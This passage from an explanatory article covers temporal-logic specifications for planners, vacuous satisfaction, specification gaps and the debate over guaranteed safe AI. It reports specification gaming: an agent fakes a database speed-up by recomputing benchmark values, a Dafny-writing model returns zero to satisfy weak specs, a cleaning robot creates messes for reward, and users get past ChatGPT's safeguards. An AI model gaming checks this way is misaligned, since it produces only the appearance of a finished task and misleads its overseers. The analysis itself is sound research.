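|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Self-assessment | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.255 | 0.234 |
| Internal measure | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.259 | 0.238 |

The comparison slightly favours STL, because the STL columns show the best of 15 versions and the other columns show the best of eight. STL brings no benefit for word probabilities. The lowest calibration error, 0.056, came from the second formula after smoothing the signal, but that version's Brier score of 0.253 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a program would get by assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer. The paper's text also gives 0.056 as the Brier score, which contradicts its table.

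The second formula's definition suggests why. If confidence is constant, Δc is zero and the robustness is ε, whether that confidence is 0.2 or 0.9. Nearly constant signals therefore get about the same score. Mao and colleagues tune ε on separate data, and a value near the overall share of correct answers would make the scores well calibrated, but they would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

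*Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, learns the formulas from answers labelled correct or incorrect and uses a second network to adjust the thresholds to each question. On CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, its calibration error for the newer model Qwen3-8B was 0.035, compared with 0.200 for the average word probability. Telling correct answers from incorrect ones remained difficult. In a comparison of different numbers of formulas, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one in at most 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

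The labels connect these formulas to correctness, but the connection weakens on other tasks. The follow-up applied formulas learned on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning problems, to three other benchmarks. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, the formulas that describe wrong answers transferred better alone than combined with those that describe correct answers. For Qwen3-8B on CLadder, the calibration error was 0.084 with the wrong-answer formulas alone and 0.258 with both kinds, compared with 0.057 for formulas learned on CLadder itself.

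## When is a formula satisfied and the behaviour still wrong?

STL can express many requirements that the author of a formula never thinks to include. The specification gap is the difference between what a formula requires and what people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls it the requirement gap in software and distinguishes it from the model gap, the difference between the real world and the checker's model of it. A correct proof closes neither gap, because it covers only the written requirements and the modelled world.

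### Missing requirements

The parking formula φ = G[0,5](d ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,5](g ≤ 1) doesn't limit speed or jerk. Suppose the car starts from rest 10 m from the goal, with the obstacle well out of the way, and a planner minimises effort, measured as the integral of squared acceleration over time. The car has to cover 9 m in five seconds. On the least-effort path, it is still moving at 2.7 m/s when it comes within a metre of the goal, because φ doesn't require it to stop and stopping there would take four times the effort.

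An engineer who notices this can require the car to stand still in the bay and can limit its acceleration and jerk, but the formula would still allow it to park across the line of the next bay. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that a list of requirements is complete. People often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the rule behind their judgement, and they learn what they want by seeing what a system does. In one example from Krentsel and colleagues, an AI agent had to speed up a database, but nobody had written down that the database must store what its users give it. The agent achieved a sixfold gain by recalculating the predictable values in the speed test instead of storing them.

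### Empty satisfaction

Let r be the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian and v the car's speed in m/s. The rule "whenever a pedestrian is near, slow down within two seconds" could be

G[0,10]( r ≤ 10 → F[0,2](v ≤ 3) )

A formula may require a car to stay below a set speed whenever a pedestrian is within 10 m. If a generator never produces a pedestrian that close, all its trajectories satisfy the formula, however fast the car drives. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

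A run with no pedestrian nearby automatically satisfies a rule about how to drive near pedestrians, which can make test results look much stronger than they are. If 299 runs pass but a pedestrian came near in only 15 of them, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 18% for drives with a pedestrian nearby, rather than rates above 1%.

Robustness makes the problem worse. At each moment, the robustness of the "if … then" condition is the larger of r − 10 and the best value of 3 − v in the next two seconds. If the pedestrian is 4 m away and the car slows to 1 m/s, the robustness is 2. If the nearest pedestrian is 60 m away, the robustness is at least 50. When a generator places the pedestrians as well as the car, guidance can therefore raise ρ more by moving the pedestrians away than by making the car brake.

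*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a test for vacuous satisfaction. The test replaces the formula with one that is true only if the "if" part never happens, here G[0,10](r > 10). A trajectory that satisfies the new formula satisfies the original vacuously, so it provides no evidence about braking. Inspecting the original formula alone can't reveal the problem, because whether the "if" part happens depends on the trajectories the system produces.

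This test misses a car that always crawls at 2 m/s and so satisfies the rule without reacting to anyone. A broader definition, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) attributes to Beer and colleagues, covers both cases. It calls satisfaction vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result. On the empty street, "speed up" could replace "slow down", and for the crawling car, "at any time" could replace "whenever a pedestrian is near". Someone still has to decide whether a vacuous result is a fault, since a delivery robot may be meant to crawl.

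### Behaviour between samples

On the example path, the car is 2.5 m from the obstacle at t = 3 and 3 m away at t = 4. Suppose the obstacle stands still and the car moves at no more than 2 m/s during that second. Then s seconds after t = 3, the distance is at least 2.5 − 2s, given the first reading, and at least 3 − 2(1 − s) = 1 + 2s, given the second. The two limits are equal at s = 0.375, where both are 1.75 m. Every sample satisfies d ≥ 2, but as far as these readings show, the car could have come 25 cm too close between them.

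For any two neighbouring readings d₁ and d₂, the lowest possible distance between them is

(d₁ + d₂ − LΔ) / 2

where L is the top speed and Δ the time between samples.

In this case, the distances to the goal rule out the violation. The car gets 2 m closer to the goal in the same second, so at 2 m/s it has to drive straight towards the goal, and on that line it stays at least 2.48 m from the obstacle. At 3 m/s, which the path reaches between t = 1 and t = 2, the car would have time for a detour to within about 1.4 m of the obstacle. A monitor for φ doesn't combine the distances in this way, because it evaluates each predicate separately.

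The simplest remedy is to require an extra distance of LΔ/2 at every sample. With one sample per second and a top speed of 2 m/s, the car would have to be 3 m away at each sample, and a planner would reject the example path even if it is safe. Sampling ten times per second reduces the extra distance to 10 cm.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe build the requirement into the equations of motion instead. Earlier methods did this for "always" by adding a state that records violations at any time. For example, a variable y could start at zero and grow at the rate (2 − d)² whenever the distance d is below 2. If y is still zero at the end, the car kept its distance throughout. Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend the idea to "eventually" and "until", using integrals over time where sampled versions use sums and products. They demonstrate it on a simple moving point and a quadrotor flight problem.

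The optimiser's settings still limit how accurate the result is. If the distance falls to 1.75 m and rises again at 2 m/s, y ends at about 0.005, so a solver that tolerates an error of 0.01 in y would accept the path. The method also needs equations of motion. A generative model that outputs only samples doesn't define the movement between them, so an engineer has to choose how to connect the samples before checking that movement.

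### When the model is wrong

A plan can satisfy φ at every moment while the path the car actually drives violates it, for example because the tyres slip or the car's position estimate is off. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works on learned models that predict the consequences of actions. Yu concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors in observation, memory, predicted motion or execution can carry over into decisions and persist when the model learns from the results.

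Choosing the plan with the highest predicted ρ can select one whose ρ the model greatly overestimates. Suppose a program draws 1,024 plans, as TeLoGraF did in testing, and all of them would actually miss the requirement by 0.2 m. If the model's errors in ρ are independent and normally distributed with zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the chosen plan will on average appear to satisfy the formula by about 0.12 m. A safety margin based on the typical error for a single plan is therefore too small when the program picks the best of a thousand.

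### Conflicting rules

Suppose a broken-down van blocks part of a lane. One rule requires 1.5 m of clearance from the van and another forbids crossing the centre line, but the lane is half a metre too narrow for both. Stopping behind the van satisfies both rules, but then the car never arrives. If it has to pass, it can cross the line by different amounts:

| Distance over the line | Clearance margin (m) | Line margin (m) | Robustness of both rules together |
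|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 m | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An optimiser that maximises ρ picks the middle row, which breaks both rules. Most people would probably cross the line and keep the full clearance if no one were coming.

Ranking the rules gives that answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) does this in its self-driving car example with a "rulebook", an idea from Censi and colleagues (2019). Each rule assigns a value to a behaviour, and the rules are ordered by priority. A rule can be a temporal-logic formula, a cost function or a limit on a probability. If the clearance rule ranks above the line rule, the planner minimises the clearance violation first and then the distance over the line, so it picks the last row.

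A strict ranking can also produce absurd choices. The car would drive any distance on the wrong side of the road to increase the clearance from 1.49 m to 1.50 m, unless a rule about oncoming traffic ranks above the clearance rule. The order may also leave some pairs of rules unranked, in which case it may not determine which option to choose.

Software can find contradictions between rules, but someone has to decide which rule takes priority. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to derive driving rules from legal and safety principles, and an automated reasoning tool to check new rules against existing ones, in two driving scenarios. The language model also selects which conditions to treat as necessary for a goal, so the logical check can't show that the rules are complete.

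### Why optimisation makes omissions worse

A generator trained on human driving usually slows down before a parking bay, even if the formula contains no speed limit, because the drivers in its data did. An optimiser has no such data to imitate, so it won't slow down if doing so takes extra time or effort and the formula doesn't require it. Strong guidance has a similar effect on a generator, because it moves the output away from the training data.

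Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. A substitute such as "distance to the obstacle" may match people's idea of safety in ordinary driving but not on the unusual paths an optimiser finds. They recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise ends. Meng and Fan's loss, for example, stops rewarding extra margin once ρ reaches 0.5. Such a limit doesn't help if the planner also minimises travel time, because it keeps optimising for time after the formula is satisfied.

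### Reward from a program verifier

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) observed a model exploiting weak specifications, though for code rather than trajectories. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task came with a formal specification, and the verifier tried to prove that the program met it for every permitted input. A program earned the full reward if the proof succeeded and part of the reward if it only compiled.

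The average reward on new tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan inspected five tasks whose answers the software had logged throughout training. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program always returned zero. Another was to calculate the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a function that did this, and the program called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier's results were correct.

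Five tasks can't show how much of the overall gain came from such shortcuts. To remove weak specifications, Tan had another language model rate 2,334 tasks from a wider collection and kept 1,149. In a new training run on those, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower reward doesn't measure the earlier exploitation either. A later run reached a 31.1% success rate, but with a larger model and up to four attempts per task.

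The result qualifies a claim by David Dalrymple, who at the time directed a research programme on mathematical safety guarantees at the British funding agency ARIA. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he argued that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. A proof checker does reject programs that pass the tests but violate the specification, but it will still accept a program that always returns zero if the specification allows it.

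Li and colleagues (2016) presented temporal logic as a way to avoid exploitable rewards. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for every mess it removes and learns to make messes first. Under the formula F G(no mess), extra messes earn nothing. A minimum can also be harder to exploit than a sum. One of their hand-written rewards adds points for distance from obstacles, so a robot arm can make up for missing the goal by staying far from the obstacles. It can't do this under the formula "reach the goal and avoid the obstacles", because the formula's robustness is the minimum of the two parts' robustness.

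Temporal logic therefore prevents some mistakes in turning a requirement into a reward, but it doesn't add requirements that the author forgot. If the formula counts a room as having "no mess" when no mess is visible to the camera, the robot can satisfy it by pushing the rubbish under a carpet. Li and colleagues judged success by the same formula, so their experiments couldn't reveal such an omission. Tan's results don't show how often a robot would find such an omission. A robot has no helper function to call, but a formula that an empty street satisfies resembles a specification that accepts zero.

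### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers also dispute how far formal guarantees can go for AI in general. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which every guarantee rests on a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that testing can find failures but can't rule them out. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though developers had tested it for months.

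"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0 to level 7. Hand-written formulas about limited properties, such as keeping a distance, are at level 3. Formulas with learned predicates are at level 4, and level 7 covers everything people might want in every situation. According to the paper, specifications become harder to write as the setting becomes more open. "No collisions" is fairly easy to formalise, but "no harmful advice" from a chatbot would need a detailed model of the advice's effects on people.

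Critics object that open-ended settings don't allow an adequate world model or specification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says verifying a system against a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather analyse specific threats directly. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and is extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

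Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, this lower bound is 95% for five seconds of driving but practically zero for an hour. Keeping it at 95% for an hour would require an ε of about 1.4 in a million, and someone would have to justify that number.

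Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible actions and having the verifier check the system against each of them. A set wide enough to be safe can make the system useless. Suppose a pedestrian 2 m from the lane may run into the lane at 3 m/s at any moment, and a car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². To be certain of never hitting the pedestrian, the car must pass at no more than about 2.7 m/s, or 10 km/h. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the proposal, asks how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

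Dalrymple and colleagues also give two more general replies. The first is that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if it can predict their effects, so accurate world models must be possible where the danger is greatest. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can inspect, and they expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in models of people. The second is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they may still be false.

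The disagreement continued in 2026. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that no finite verifier can certify every compliant case, however much computing power it has. The result concerns cases of unlimited complexity, so it doesn't rule out choosing a controller simple enough to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* is more optimistic, proposing that agents learn world models that can be formally analysed. It cites methods that measure a learned model's error, but the complete system is still only a proposal.

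ARIA, the proposal's main public funder in Britain, has narrowed its plans. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that the original hope was for countries to agree to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", but that timely agreement now seems less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann attributes the shift in funding to faster progress in AI, not to the critics' arguments. The change still brings the programme closer to cases where the critics' objection is weaker, because engineers can describe software much more completely than a street.

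### Trajectories that should fail

Ammann also expects that as AI produces more proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. One practical test is to collect trajectories that are clearly unacceptable and check that the formula rejects them. For the parking formula φ, the results might be:

| Unacceptable trajectory | Does φ reject it? | Requirement that would reject it |
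|---|---|---|
| The car never leaves its starting point | Yes | – |
| The car passes 1.5 m from the obstacle | Yes | – |
| The car drives through the bay at 2.7 m/s | No | F[0,5] G[0,2](g ≤ 1 ∧ v ≤ 0.1) |
| The car brakes so hard that passengers are thrown forward | No | A limit on acceleration and jerk |
| The car stops across the line of the next bay | No | A smaller goal region and a limit on the car's angle |

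The same collection can be reused after every change to the formula. It should also include good trajectories, because a formula that rejects everything would pass a test with only bad ones.

The test covers only failures that someone has thought of, and the reader studies suggest that people tend to overlook losing examples. An optimiser can help by searching for trajectories that satisfy the formula but push another quantity, such as speed or jerk, to an extreme. People can then judge these trajectories. Because optimisers tend to exploit omissions in a formula, the search can reveal them before the system is in use, but someone still has to choose which quantities to push.

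### Monitoring in use

Dalrymple and colleagues' driving example includes monitors that check during the drive whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over with a smaller set of core safety requirements. The safety guarantee is conditional on the world model, and a monitor can check part of that condition. A commenter on the *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* post, who supports monitoring, overlooks this in calling it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee.

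A monitor can still detect a false assumption too late. Suppose a proof assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², and so stop from 20 m/s in 25 m. On a wet road it can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 40 m. If the monitor estimates the road's grip from how the car slows down, it detects the error only once the car is braking. The system needs an earlier sign, such as rain on the windscreen, or has to keep a larger distance from the start.

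Monitoring the formula doesn't reveal missing requirements, because a car that races through the parking bay satisfies φ in use just as it did in testing. Krentsel and colleagues therefore propose collecting evidence from use and letting the people responsible revise the requirements, the model or the checker whenever they reject a behaviour. For example, passengers' complaints about hard braking could lead to a limit on jerk. Some omissions will be discovered only after they cause harm, so Krentsel and colleagues also want developers to limit the damage a system can do in the meantime.
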